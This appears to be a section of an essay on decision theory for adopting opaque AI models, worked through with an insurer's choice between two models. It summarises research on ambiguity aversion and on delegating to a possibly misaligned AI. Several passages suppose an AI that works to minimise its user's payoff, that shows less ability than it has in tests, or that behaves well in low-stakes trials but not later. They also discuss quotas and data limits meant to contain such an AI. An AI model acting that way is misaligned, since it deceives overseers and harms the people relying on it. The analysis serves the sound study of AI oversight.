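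Al-Najjar and Weinstein quote the game theorist Roger Myerson, who observed that people usually offer bets only when they have special information or beliefs. An experimenter has no such motive, but offers without one are so unusual that subjects may respond as they would to an ordinary bet. Under mild conditions, anyone who is ambiguity averse behaves as if an adversary were choosing the odds, which fits this explanation. Al-Najjar and Weinstein accept that the basic experiments cannot show whether people are misapplying a sensible suspicion of bets or simply dislike ambiguity. Whichever is true, a buyer of AI models needs to know whether anyone can shift the odds against them.

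The supplier is one party that may work against the user, because it usually knows more about the model. The economist Richard Zeckhauser suggested that investors compare their own knowledge with the other side's. He thought they were too careless when the other side might know more, and too cautious when it was equally ignorant. The insurer could test whether the supplier of Model C knows more by offering it a yearly fee to cover the loss of 500. The cover would cost the supplier 5 a year on average if p is 1%, and 75 if p is 15%. A supplier that turns down a fee of 20 may just dislike risk, but it may also know that p is above 4%. That refusal would be a better reason for caution than the width of the range for p.

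### Error, attack and aims

When Model C makes an ordinary error, such as misreading a policy, nobody chose it, and the insurer's reliance on the model doesn't make such errors more frequent. The true value of p could still be 15%, but no adversary is working to make it so, and the strategic argument therefore gives no reason to plan for the worst. An insurer that still plans for the worst needs to justify it with the other arguments for ambiguity aversion.

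Attackers are different because they choose the inputs. Suppose Model C overpays whenever a claim combines certain facts, which happens in one honest claim in 100,000. An insurer that handles 50,000 claims a year would overpay this way about once every two years. But a fraudster who discovers the combination can use it in every claim he sends, so its frequency in honest claims no longer predicts how often the insurer will overpay. The insurer should reason about worst-case inputs and ask how much someone could take before it noticed. It can still use its fraud records to estimate how many people are likely to try. Fraudsters want money, so they have no reason to seek out failures that hurt the insurer but pay nobody.

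Random choice is also more useful against an opponent than it was between Models W and C. Suppose a fraudster can tailor a claim to either of two opaque models, so that he gets 100 if that model reviews it and nothing if the other does. If the insurer always uses the same model, he can target it and get 100. If the insurer tosses a coin to choose the model after each claim arrives, he gets 50 on average whichever model he targets.

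The strategic argument supports worst-case reasoning about how a misaligned model might behave, but not about how likely it is to be misaligned. Whether the model has harmful aims is settled before the insurer decides to use it, so the insurer can treat this as an ordinary unknown probability. But if the model does have such aims, what it does will depend on what the insurer allows, so it makes sense to consider the worst it could do.

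### An AI that either helps or harms

*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026) studies an organisation that cannot tell whether its AI is aligned. In the main example, a hospital must decide which patients receive a risky treatment. A treated patient who benefits adds 1 to the hospital's payoff, one who doesn't subtracts 1, and an untreated patient counts as 0. The hospital knows what share of each group, such as an age band, would benefit, but not which patients. The AI can use further data, such as scans and lab results, to identify them.

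The hospital also doesn't know how the further data relate to benefit (the data-generating process). The data might identify every patient who would benefit, or they might be useless. The hospital's set of priors contains every relation that fits the known group rates. The AI knows the true relation and uses it to maximize the hospital's payoff if it is aligned, or to minimize that payoff if it is misaligned. The hospital can't check the AI's individual choices, but it can fix the share of each group that gets the treatment.

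Each policy then has a best case, in which the AI is aligned and the data are as helpful as possible, and a worst case, in which the AI works against the hospital and the data are as unhelpful as possible. Fudenberg and Liang plot the best case against the worst case. The *risk-reward frontier* consists of the policies that cannot be improved in one case without a loss in the other.

Suppose half of a group of 100 patients would benefit from treatment. If the hospital ignores the AI, it can treat everyone or no one, and the payoff is 0 either way. If it lets the AI choose 50 patients to treat, an aligned AI can choose the 50 who would benefit, for an average payoff of 0.5 across all 100 patients. A misaligned AI can choose the other 50, for an average of −0.5. Letting the AI choose only 20 patients gives 0.2 or −0.2. These points lie on a line with a slope of −1, so raising the best-case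 payoff lowers the worst-case payoff by the same amount.

The possible gain also equals the possible loss in other groups. If 70 of 100 patients would benefit, treating everyone yields 0.4 per patient. An aligned AI that chooses which 70 to treat can raise this to 0.7. A misaligned one would treat all 30 patients who would not benefit and 40 who would, which yields 0.1. Relying on the AI could thus gain or lose the hospital 0.3 per patient. The hospital should rely on the AI fully if it puts less than half of the weight on the worst case and ignore it if it puts more than half, since no policy in between does strictly better.

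This symmetry depends on a mistake losing as much as a success gains. In an earlier version of the paper, Fudenberg and Liang (2025) explain that the rate of exchange between worst-case loss and best-case gain is the ratio of those two amounts. If a wrong payment costs an insurer five times what a right one gains, each unit of best-case gain comes with five units of worst-case loss. For claims that deserve payment less than half the time, the insurer should then rely on the AI only if the insurer gives the worst case less than a sixth of the weight.

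### Limiting rates and inputs

Fixing the treatment rate limits how much harm a misaligned AI can do. In a group where 30% would benefit, an AI with no limit on the rate could treat the 70% who would not, for a payoff of −0.7. If the hospital fixes the rate at 30%, the worst payoff is −0.3. Lowering the rate further reduces the best payoff by as much as it improves the worst.

Limiting the AI's data can improve the ratio of possible gain to possible loss. Suppose the hospital gives the AI only data that it knows are too coarse to single out any set of patients in which fewer than a third would benefit. In a group of 120 patients, 60 of whom would benefit, it lets the AI choose 30. An aligned AI may still be able to find 30 patients who all benefit, for a total of 30. The worst a misaligned AI can do is choose 30 patients of whom 10 benefit, for a total of −10. The possible gain is now three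 times the possible loss. A hospital that put 9/16 of the weight on the worst case would refuse to rely on an AI with unrestricted data, but under Fudenberg and Liang's formula this arrangement would be its best available option.

The best limits on the AI's data depend on whether most patients in a group would benefit. Where most would not, the hospital should allow data that can identify sure beneficiaries but may want to restrict data that could identify the patients most likely to suffer harm. Where most would benefit, the AI is used to identify whom to leave out, so the advice reverses.

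Fudenberg and Liang also work out which groups the hospital should delegate first. For each of the three age groups in their example, their formulas give the weight on the worst case at which the hospital should stop relying on the AI.

| Age group | Share who would benefit | Weight on the worst case at which reliance ends |
|---|---|---|
| 18–39 | 52% | 0.96 |
| 40–75 | 70% | 0.71 |
| Over 75 | 10% | 0.56 |

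The hospital should start with the group whose benefit rate is closest to 50%. Its own rule is least useful there, because treating everyone or no one is right only about half the time. Coarse data also protect the hospital better in that group. Limiting the data cannot raise the benefit rate of the worst-chosen patients above that of the whole group, so among the over-75s a misaligned AI can always choose patients of whom at least 90% would not benefit. An insurer following this advice would first delegate the claims that its own rules decide least reliably. In a June revision, Fudenberg and Liang extend the ranking to unequal stakes. If a wrong payment costs three times what a right one gains, the insurer should pay only when a claim has more than a 75% chance of being valid, and it should start delegating with the group whose rate of valid claims is closest to 75%.

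The limit on rates is practical because an organisation only has to count. The limit on data is harder to apply, since the hospital must know how informative the data could be without knowing what they show. Fudenberg and Liang assume that the hospital can find data with any bounds it likes, and leave deriving the bounds from real data to future work. A hospital might be able to derive them for data with a few coarse columns, but an insurer whose model reads whole letters could hardly show that nothing in the text would identify the least deserving claims.

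### Attitude or probability

Fudenberg and Liang's hospital maximises

η × worst case + (1 − η) × best case,

which is the Hurwicz criterion applied to policies. The weight η can express an attitude, in which case the hospital has no probability of misalignment and is simply this cautious about not knowing. But as Fudenberg and Liang pointed out in the 2025 version, it can also be the probability that the AI is misaligned. The hospital is then an ordinary expected-utility maximiser.

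Two directors who both use a weight of 0.4 will make the same choice today, even if one uses it as the probability of misalignment and the other as a measure of caution. They may choose differently after a convincing audit finds no sign of misalignment. The first director should lower the weight, while the second may keep it because it was never an estimate. A third director might think the evidence only narrows the chance of misalignment to between 1% and 40%, and apply maxmin. In the group with a 50% benefit rate, relying on the AI then guarantees 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1, which is still better than ignoring it. So a director can be averse to ambiguity about alignment and still delegate.

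Reading the weight as a probability is complicated because the best case requires informative data as well as an aligned AI. Suppose 30 out of 100 patients would benefit from treatment and the hospital lets the AI choose 30 to treat. If the data are useless, even an aligned AI can only pick at random, so on average 9 of the 30 benefit and 21 don't, for a net loss of 12. If the data are equally likely to be useless or perfect, relying on the AI has a positive expected benefit only when the chance of misalignment is below 30%, compared with 50% when the data are sure to be perfect. Fudenberg and Liang list separating these two uncertainties as an open question.

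In *Robust Trust*, Dworczak and Smolin (2026) model the AI as an adviser with a known chance of being aligned, and assume the worst only about what it says if it is misaligned. They stress that this assumption reflects the user's inability to rule out any output, not a belief that the AI is hostile.

Suppose a mechanic asks such an adviser which of two equally likely faults an engine has. An aligned adviser always names the right fault and a misaligned one always names the wrong fault, so the advice is right exactly as often as the adviser is aligned. The mechanic's own guess would be right half the time, so following the advice helps only if the chance of alignment is above one half. With 20 equally likely faults, a guess is right 5% of the time, so the advice helps once the chance of alignment exceeds 5%, assuming all wrong answers are equally bad. More generally, Dworczak and Smolin prove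 that advice always helps when the chance of alignment is above one half, provided information is useful at all, and that the threshold can be as low as one divided by the number of possible states.

The best way to use the advice is to accept moderate reports and pull extreme ones back to the edge of the accepted range. For example, a user who accepts probabilities between 20% and 80% would treat a report of 97% as 80%. An insurer could apply this by limiting how much a single confident output changes the money set aside for a claim.

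### Accuracy, alignment and reach

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) assumes that a person deciding whether to delegate maximises expected utility rather than planning for the worst case. The paper notes that people already delegate to agents whose values differ from their own, such as financial advisers who charge more than their clients would like. Whether this is sensible depends on three things the person is uncertain about: the agent's accuracy, its alignment and its *reach*, meaning the options and problems it has access to.

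They first suppose that the agent shares the person's values and options, and ask when she should be willing to hand over any decision whatever. A 2021 theorem by Kevin Dorst and colleagues gives the answer. She should do so exactly when she *totally trusts* the agent, which means that

E_π[X | E(X) ≥ t] ≥ t for every quantity X and every number t.

Here E(X) is the agent's estimate of X, and E_π is her own expectation. If she learned only that a model's estimate of a claim's cost was at least 1,000, she would also expect the claim to cost at least 1,000, and she would defer in the same way on every other subject. The condition fails if there is even one subject on which she wouldn't defer, because some decision could depend on it.

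The requirement is stricter when the agent's values may differ from the user's. Herrmann and colleagues prove that a user should delegate every decision only if, after learning exactly what the agent believes and wants, she would never prefer one option to another unless the agent did too. They assume that the agent is certain of its own beliefs and values, and that the range of possible options is rich enough. The condition is this strict because "every decision" includes any choice between two options on which the user and the agent disagree. Suppose an insurer's model puts slightly more weight on speed than the insurer does. This makes no difference on most claims, but delegating every decision means letting the model immediately pay at least one claim that the insurer would rather hold for a day.

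If she delegates only decisions of a certain kind, such disagreements may never matter. In one of their examples, a woman will be offered a ticket that pays 1 if it rains, at a price she doesn't yet know. She thinks rain is 50% likely. A forecaster will put the probability at 60% or 40%, but she thinks he is so underconfident that it will certainly rain if he says 60% and certainly won't if he says 40%. If the ticket costs 0.55, she would refuse it, but he would buy it only when it was going to rain, gaining 0.225 on average. If it costs 0.90, he would never buy it. She would disagree with his refusal if she heard him say 60%, but she loses nothing by delegating, because without his forecast she would have refused too. At every price, delegating is at least as good as deciding on her own.

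Misalignment can still outweigh better information. Herrmann and colleagues describe Alice, who may open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, for an average of 2. Bob learns one value that is not in the box, and if he shared her values, letting him decide would raise her average to 2.33. But Bob's payoff from opening the box is either 4 higher or 3 lower than hers, so he sometimes opens bad boxes and leaves good ones shut. Letting him decide gives her an average of 1.92, so she should decide for herself, though she would do better to let him decide if his bias were small enough.

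The result also depends on which options each party can reach. In another of their examples, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and values, but she can reach only three boxes, worth an average of 0.67 if she chooses well. He can also reach two boxes that contain only gains, which raises the average to 1.90. Even if he kept 1 for himself each time, she would still be better off. If the worst option within his reach were better than the best within hers, she should delegate even to a Bob who wanted to minimise her payoff. But greater reach can also bring in much worse options, and an AI may create situations that a person would never face, such as high-stakes automated negotiations. To compare delegating with choosing for herself, Alice has to estimate which decisions would arise in each case and how well each party would make them.

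### Where the advice differs

Suppose an insurer thinks there is a 2% chance that its model is misaligned but could not defend the figure to an auditor. Half of the claims in one category deserve payment, right and wrong payments count equally, and an aligned model could tell the claims apart perfectly. Even if a misaligned model gets every claim wrong, the expected utility of delegating is 0.98 × 0.5 − 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.48 per claim, so by that standard the insurer should delegate. A board that distrusts the 2% and therefore puts a weight of 0.6 on the worst case would ignore the model. This is the familiar disagreement over ambiguity aversion, and it disappears if the board treats its weight as a probability.

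The two accounts differ more deeply on which work to delegate first. For Fudenberg and Liang, it is the category whose base rate is nearest the threshold. For Herrmann and colleagues, it is the category where the model's decisions are expected to improve most on the staff's, which may be a different one. If only 10% of the claims in some category are fraudulent but the model has a long record of finding them, an expected-utility maximiser might start there. Fudenberg and Liang's ranking cannot use that record, because they assume the organisation knows nothing beyond the bounds about how the inputs relate to the outcome. Their ranking therefore suits a new system better than one with years of results.

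They would also disagree about a trial. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that an organisation could learn from experience whether to delegate, though they think this becomes less suitable as the stakes rise. Fudenberg and Liang assume the organisation decides only once, and they leave learning for later work. A trial on small claims can show how accurate the model is, but it is weaker evidence of alignment, because a misaligned model might behave differently when more was at stake. An insurer could reasonably use trial results to estimate accuracy while keeping the limits it set to guard against misalignment.

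The expected-utility account and Fudenberg and Liang's also differ on wider permissions. On the first, if Model C could also negotiate settlements, its greater reach might justify delegating to it despite some misalignment. In Fudenberg and Liang's simplest case, wider discretion helps a misaligned AI as much as an aligned one. The expected-utility account seems the better guide for routine decisions when the averages can be estimated tolerably well, because it factors in how good the model is. Where nobody can defend a probability of misalignment, Fudenberg and Liang's limits are more useful, because the insurer can set a quota without one.

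### Would a misaligned AI do its worst?

Assuming that a misaligned AI does the greatest possible harm gives a guarantee, as maxmin does, and spares the organisation from guessing the AI's objective. However, the assumption is implausible as a forecast. The June revision says that a misaligned AI need not be malicious. Its effective objective need only differ from the designer's, for instance because developers trained it on a measurable stand-in for the real goal. An insurer's model that had learned to minimise complaints would pay too much to persistent claimants. But this objective would not lead it to seek out the least deserving claims, and many of its decisions would still be right. Fudenberg and Liang name this kind of partial alignment as an open problem. They also assume that the AI knows exactly how the data relate to the outcome, which makes a misaligned AI more effective at doing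 harm than a real system is likely to be.

Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, represent misalignment as a bias of unknown size and direction. In their simplest setting, the user wants an action to match some fact about the world, and the cost of a miss is its square. An AI that knows the fact and is free to act will miss by exactly its bias, b, so the expected cost is

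E[b²] = (average bias)² + variance of the bias.

Suppose the right amount to set aside for a claim varies with a standard deviation of 10. An insurer that always sets aside the average has an expected squared error of 10² = 100. If it believes the model's bias averages 3 with a standard deviation of 4, the model's expected squared error is 3² + 4² = 25, and the insurer should use the model. If the standard deviation is 12 instead, the model's expected squared error is 3² + 12² = 153, and the insurer should keep setting aside the average. Bergemann and colleagues use the spread of these beliefs to represent interpretability, with a narrower spread meaning a better-understood model. Opacity therefore counts against a model even for a user who is indifferent to ambiguity, because squaring gives large errors disproportionate weight. A user who assumed the worst possible bias, with no limit on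 its size, would never let an AI set the amount.

Their framework also covers permissions that depend on how capable a model appears in tests. They assume that a model can show less ability than it has, but not more. If more capable models are less biased, the user can give wider permissions to models that show more ability. In one version of the problem, this works as well for the user as knowing each model's ability and bias. If more capable models are more biased, the test results don't help, and the user does best by offering every model the same permissions.

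The assumption of greatest harm can also be too mild, because it covers only the harms included in the formal model. Fudenberg and Liang's misaligned AI obeys the treatment rate and affects only who gets treated. A real system with other permissions could do damage that the calculation omits. Before using a worst case, an organisation should check that the assumed limits on the system would hold and that the list of possible harms matches what the system can reach.

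The choice between Models W and C depends heavily on how much harm a misaligned Model C is assumed to cause. Suppose ordinary errors give Model C a 3% chance of the loss of 500, so that it is worth 85 if it is aligned. If a misaligned Model C would certainly cause the loss, it would be worth −400, and the insurer should choose C over W only if the chance of misalignment is below about 7%. If it would cause the loss in one year out of five, it would be worth 0, and the insurer could accept a chance of misalignment of up to 41%. If its permissions let it cause a loss of 2,000 and it would certainly do so, the limit falls below 2%.

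The insurer has more control over those permissions than over the model's aims. With the clerk who costs 10 a year and limits the loss to 200, Model C is worth 84 if it is aligned and −110 if it is misaligned and causes as much harm as it can. The insurer could then accept up to about an 18% chance of misalignment, provided the clerk's check works as well against a misaligned model as against an honest mistake.

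## How people and organisations choose in practice

Theories of ambiguity aversion usually start from Ellsberg's bets, in which people try to win a prize at moderate odds. A firm that adopts an AI model worries mainly about a large but unlikely loss. In experiments, people treat unknown odds differently in these two situations.

### Gains, losses and long odds

*Ambiguity Aversion is the Exception* (2015) reports an experiment in which more than 500 people chose between known and unknown odds of gains, losses and mixtures of the two. Participants showed the usual aversion to unknown odds when they had a moderate chance of a gain, but most were neutral when losses were possible or the probabilities were lower.

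| | Unlikely | Moderately likely |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | Sought unknown odds | Avoided unknown odds |
| Loss | Avoided unknown odds | Sought unknown odds |

One explanation is *likelihood insensitivity*. When the odds are vague, people act as if likely and unlikely events were both closer to 50% than they are. This makes a small chance of a gain more attractive and a small chance of a loss more alarming. In an American survey that used urns with balls of ten colours, 60% of respondents preferred the unknown odds when only one colour won, but 58% preferred the known odds when nine colours won.

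*The Distribution of Ambiguity Attitudes* (von Gaudecker, Wogrolly and Zimpelmann, 2022) used six rounds of questions about financial markets and climate change to estimate each person's ambiguity aversion, likelihood insensitivity and tendency to make errors. All three varied widely across the population but were stable over time. A firm's attitude to an opaque model may therefore depend on who sits on its board.

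The average aversion seems to be mild. Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026), in *Ever since Ellsberg*, analysed the choices of 154 people who repeatedly divided a budget among three assets, each paying out in a different state. Participants knew that one state had a probability of 1/3, but not how the other two shared the remaining 2/3. They could avoid the ambiguity by holding equal amounts of the two assets with unknown odds. A rule like the Hurwicz criterion fit the choices of 43% of participants better, while assigning a single probability to each state fit those of 45% better. The best-fitting weight on the worst case was typically just above one half, where exactly one half means no aversion. The insurer in the numerical example rejects Model C only at a weight above 0.64, so a board with this typical attitude would accept it.

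Some apparent aversion may also come from forcing people to choose. In *What I Disbelieve* (2026), 49% of participants made Ellsberg's choices in the first round of bets, but only 1.4% did so over four rounds, which let them show indifference. An indifferent person who picks at random will make Ellsberg's choices in a quarter of single rounds. The 1.4% is probably too low, since someone with a real aversion can make a mistake in one of the four rounds, but the drop is so large that a single pair of bets seems to be weak evidence about any individual.

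### Rare and large losses

People tend to avoid unknown odds of both unlikely losses and likely gains. Those who are not neutral towards ambiguity would therefore be expected to avoid Model C, whether the supplier describes it as having a 1% to 15% chance of a loss or an 85% to 99% chance of a good year. Summaries that say people seek ambiguity when they face losses can mislead a buyer if they do not distinguish unlikely losses from likely ones. For example, Knowledge at Wharton's *How Ambiguity Aversion Affects Investment Choices* quotes researchers who found ambiguity seeking "for unlikely gains and for losses", without making that distinction. The finding might apply to a firm whose present system loses money in most years, and which would rather gamble on an unknown model than accept another probable loss.

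A little insensitivity is enough to change the insurer's choice. A board that moves its estimate of p 14% of the way from the weighted average of 3.6% towards 50% will act as if p were 10%, the break-even point. Its members may simply have trouble treating a vague small probability as small, without disliking ambiguity. The same trouble would make them too willing to take a vague small chance of a large gain.

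The experiments are a weaker guide to very large losses. Many experiments on unlikely events use probabilities between 10% and 30%, and typical stakes are around 10 euros. An insurer facing a 1 in 1,000 chance of bankruptcy is well outside this range, so the evidence supports a prediction about whether it would avoid or seek ambiguity, but gives little indication of how strongly.

How a firm sets up the comparison may also matter. *Comparative Ignorance as an Explanation of Ambiguity Aversion and Ellsberg Choices* (Koundouri, Pittis and colleagues, 2025) surveys research on the idea that people avoid a bet when a comparison makes them notice how little they know about it. On this account, directors who see two years of records for Model W beside a few weeks of trials for Model C will like C less than directors who assess it alone. Koundouri and colleagues also propose training in which people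 think through counterfactual cases, which may reduce the aversion. A board could try something similar by having separate groups value the two models before anyone compares them.

### Trust in machine forecasts

If people avoid opaque models because they dislike unknown odds, those with the strongest dislike should trust machines least. *Trusting Human Versus Machine Predictions as a Decision Under Ambiguity* comes close to testing this. In a laboratory experiment with real incentives, participants could rely on financial forecasts from a human analyst or from a machine-learning system. The researchers measured how optimistic each participant was about the accuracy of both sources and, separately, their attitudes to ambiguity about that accuracy.

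On average, the participants were ambiguity seeking, to a similar degree for both sources. They expected the machine to be more accurate, and this optimism predicted greater trust in it. Attitudes to ambiguity also mattered, in that participants who were less sensitive to likelihood were less likely to act on their own beliefs about accuracy. Participants with more financial knowledge tended to be less sensitive, perhaps because they saw more ways for a forecast to go wrong.

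The experiment is good evidence that people can distrust a machine for reasons other than ambiguity aversion, and that their beliefs about its accuracy can matter more. It is less informative about Models W and C, because both sources in the experiment had uncertain accuracy. Still, it suggests that an insurer whose staff distrust Model C should first ask them how accurate they think it is. If their estimate is far below the trial results, showing them the results may help, though it may help less with people who hardly distinguish between a 70% and a 90% chance that a forecast is right.

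Experience seems to increase trust slowly. *The Confidence Equation*, published in the Journal of Management Studies, describes six studies of corporate credit ratings in which people worked with an AI adviser over three sessions. Their first estimates moved closer to the adviser's and their accuracy improved, but they rarely stopped anchoring on their first impressions.

Seeing how a system works does not always increase trust in it. At the fashion group Tapestry, employees who decide how many items to send to each shop received recommendations from either a readable algorithm or an opaque one. According to MIT Sloan's *What is algorithmic aversion?*, they resisted the opaque one less. Experienced staff can find something to disagree with in a readable model. Their resistance can be useful if they find real faults, as doctors did with the asthma rule, and harmful if they override good advice.

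### Accuracy against transparency

In *Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts* (2025), Hunsicker, König and Langer asked 468 people, mostly from the United Kingdom, to take the role of an organisation about to deploy an AI system for eye diagnosis, hiring, credit scoring or selecting offenders for rehabilitation. The options, all described as already on the market, were a fully transparent system with 75% accuracy, a partly transparent one with 85%, and an opaque one with 95%.

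The choices, coded from 1 for the most transparent system to 3 for the most accurate, averaged 1.99 with a standard deviation of 0.82, so about a third of participants chose each system. Roughly two thirds therefore gave up at least ten percentage points of accuracy for transparency. Ambiguity about accuracy cannot explain this, because the researchers stated every system's accuracy. Many people evidently value transparency for other reasons, such as control or being able to give an explanation.

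Hunsicker and colleagues varied three features of the task and reported the effects as odds ratios. A ratio above 1 means higher odds of choosing a more accurate system, and a ratio of 1 means no effect.

| Change | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Describing performance as accuracy instead of errors | 0.81 | 0.58 to 1.14 |
| Making participants solely responsible and asking them to justify the choice | 1.45 | 1.04 to 2.03 |
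| Hiring instead of medicine | 0.53 | 0.33 to 0.86 |
| Credit scoring instead of medicine | 0.53 | 0.33 to 0.86 |
| Criminal justice instead of medicine | 0.60 | 0.37 to 0.96 |

The wording had no clear effect on which system people chose, but participants who read "95% accurate" instead of "5% errors" rated their chosen system as more competent and trusted it slightly more. The effect of responsibility disappeared in some checks that excluded participants who had missed the instruction, so Hunsicker and colleagues declined to interpret it. The field of use had the most reliable effect, with people favouring accuracy most in medicine, where the pneumonia researchers had turned down their most accurate models. The three features together explained only about 4% of the variation in choices.

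The study's participants were online volunteers who spent about seven minutes on an imaginary purchase. A hospital's managers would have more information and more to lose, and they could ask how the 95% was measured. The study still gives reason not to assume that every preference for a readable model reflects caution about unknown odds.

### Reading the choices of organisations

Professionals can also be averse to ambiguity, as Berger and Bosetti's experiment with climate policymakers showed. Howard Kunreuther and Robin Hogarth surveyed actuaries and underwriters around 1990 and found that respondents generally asked for higher premiums when the probability of a loss was vague, even if the average probability was the same. A firm that wants insurance against losses from an opaque model may therefore have to pay for the insurer's ambiguity aversion as well as its own expected losses.

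In 2025 some large American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from ordinary business policies. An insurer could refuse such risks even if it knew the odds exactly, so these requests need not show ambiguity aversion. Suppose 1,000 firms use Model C and each has a known 3.6% chance a year of losing 500. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about 36 claims a year and will nearly always have between 24 and 48. A premium of 25 per firm would cover them in almost every year. If a shared fault makes every copy fail at once, the insurer instead has a 3.6% chance each year of 1,000 claims, which would cost 500,000 against 25,000 in premiums. The expected yearly loss is the same in both cases, but few insurers could survive a year in which every copy failed.

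Buyers can also choose the weaker model for reasons unrelated to ambiguity, such as the law. Under American federal law, a lender that refuses an application for credit must be able to give the applicant specific reasons. A readable model makes this easier, whatever its failure rate. The EU's AI Act classes many uses in medicine and hiring as high-risk and, as Hunsicker and colleagues note, sets requirements for both transparency and accuracy. A transparent model that makes too many mistakes could also fail to comply, so such rules do not always favour Model W. But if the insurer cannot lawfully use Model C for some claims, the range of p is irrelevant to its choice for those claims.

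Fear of blame has more to do with the manager's interests than the firm's. Model C is worth 32 more than Model W on average. Suppose a manager gets credit equal to 1% of that gain, or 0.32. If Model C causes the loss, people will blame her for choosing it, which would be as bad for her as losing 10. Nobody will blame her for the same loss from Model W, because the firm has always used it. Her expected loss from blame if she chooses C is therefore 0.036 × 10 = 0.36, which is more than she gains. She will choose W even if she is indifferent to ambiguity and knows that p is exactly 3.6%.

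Switching costs can have the same effect for the firm as a whole. If the supplier is likely to replace Model C after two years, C's expected advantage over W totals 64. A firm that would have to spend 70 to retrain staff and connect C to its records should keep W.

A board could separate these reasons by imagining that years of records had established Model C's failure rate at 3.6%. Directors who would then accept C were probably reacting to the ambiguity, or did not believe the 3.6% average. Those who would still refuse it must have some other reason, such as the law, risk aversion, fear of blame or the cost of switching. The board could then remove most of the switching cost from the comparison by asking which model it would choose if it had neither.

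Fear of blame is harder to rule out, because a manager can defend a recorded 3.6% more easily than a guessed 3.6%. Removing the ambiguity may therefore also remove her fear of blame. It would help to ask her which model she would recommend if nobody could trace the decision to her. If her answer changes, the firm may do better to share responsibility for the decision than to gather more evidence about the model.

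### Asking a language model

A firm may also ask a language model which system to adopt, and the answer can reflect an attitude to ambiguity that nobody at the firm chose. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) offered several models a version of Ellsberg's two urns, with 50 balls in each. A red ball paid the same amount from either urn, and the researchers varied that amount and the order of the options.

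Most of the small open models tested (Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 and two versions of Olmo3-7B) chose the known urn nearly every time, far more consistently than people do. The version of Olmo3-7B that answers without reasoning first looked neutral, but its choices mostly followed the order of the options. General caution does not explain the preference for the known urn. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3-4B almost always took the option with the higher expected value when the odds were known, and it showed little aversion to losses.

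However, the test cannot show how strong the aversion is. Both urns paid the same, so even a very slight preference for the known urn would be enough to produce the same choice every time. The models also always needed a red ball to win, so they may only have suspected that the unknown urn was short of red balls. A more informative test would raise the prize for the unknown urn until the model switched. These results do not show whether any of the models would advise the insurer to give up 32 on average by choosing Model W.

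They also don't show what larger and newer models would do. The evidence on how such models treat known risks is better. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between a sure number of tokens and an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing. GPT-4.1 valued the gamble at 7.57 tokens, below its expected value of 10, while GPT-5.6 was risk neutral. Most recent models compared expected values. Claude Opus 5 was more averse to risk and its answers varied more. Changing the order of the options could move its point of indifference by nearly one token. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), nine models weighted losses between 0.9 and 1.6 times as heavily as equal gains, compared with about twice as heavily for people. A model's advice may therefore give losses less weight than a firm that counts them double, like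 the one with thin reserves in the earlier example.

Advice can also depend on how the firm words its question. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) gave six models a choice between saving a third of something for certain and gambling on saving all of it. Two of their four scenarios gave the chance of success only as a range, from 10% to 50%. The models chose the safe option less often when the text described what would be lost instead of saved. The difference ranged from 27 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 79 for Llama 4 Maverick.

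Reading more about the options helped some of the models. After the models read four short cards of details, GPT-4.1's difference fell from 62 points to 4, but GPT-4o-mini's rose from 60 to 66. Most of the added details counted against the gamble, so part of the improvement may be a general shift towards the safe option. All six models answered without reasoning first. In a test of 20 models, *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) found that wording affected the risky choices of conversational models but not those of reasoning models. A firm that wants advice on a choice like this should therefore use a reasoning model. That may not remove an aversion to unknown odds, since Tak and colleagues found it in models that were reasoning.

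In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) told older models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to think like a rational investor who maximises expected utility, but this improved their answers only modestly. Emotional instructions can have a much larger effect. When Tak and colleagues told Qwen3-4B to act as if it were afraid, it almost never gambled, even at good odds.

A firm can avoid much of this by asking the model for facts and estimates instead of a recommendation. The model could list the ways Model C might fail, suggest a range for p with reasons, and estimate the size of the loss. The board would then apply a decision rule it had already chosen. If the board also wants a recommendation, it can ask once with p between 1% and 15%, using the stated weights, and once with p known to be 3.6%. If the model recommends W in the first case and C in the second, it is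 adding an aversion to unknown odds, and the directors can decide whether they share it.

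## What caution costs, and what testing is worth

With the original second-order weights, directors who choose Model W instead of Model C because they share an aversion to unknown odds give up 32 a year on average.

| If p is | Weight | Result of choosing W instead of C |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.6 | 45 worse |
| 5% | 0.3 | 25 worse |
| 15% | 0.1 | 25 better |

Choosing W loses an expected 0.6 × 45 + 0.3 × 25 = 34.5 across the first two cases and gains an expected 0.1 × 25 = 2.5 in the third. It protects against p being 15%, but the expected loss is nearly fourteen times the expected gain.

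### A choice that produces no evidence

A year with Model W yields no evidence about p, so an insurer that keeps the same rule will make the same choice again the next year. After ten years, it will have given up 320 on average.

An insurer that follows the smooth rule with a = 0.1 values C at just under 48, so it picks W and never sees how C would perform. Two years of C without a loss would raise that value to just over 50, enough for the insurer to switch, and by its own weights the chance of two such years is 93%.

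Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues (2015), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium and Model Uncertainty*, prove a general version of this for situations in which each person's strategy is the best one given the evidence it produces. The more ambiguity averse people are, the more strategies can persist. Battigalli and colleagues write that in the long run people remain uncertain only about the strategies they haven't tried, which creates a kind of status quo bias. Battigalli, Francetich and colleagues (2019), in *Learning and self-confirming long-run biases*, extend the analysis to people who experiment actively. They argue that ambiguity aversion tends to stifle experiments and makes people more likely to get stuck in "certainty traps".

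A far-sighted insurer would count what it learns from Model C as part of C's value. This makes C more attractive but does not remove the effect of ambiguity aversion. Pourbabaee (2021), in *Robust Experimentation in the Continuous Time Bandit Problem*, considers a decision maker who divides resources over time between a safe project and a new one, whose true return is either higher or lower than the safe one's. Random shocks with an unknown distribution obscure that return, and the decision maker plans for the worst distribution. The best strategy is to use the new project only while the probability that it is better stays above a threshold, which rises with ambiguity aversion.

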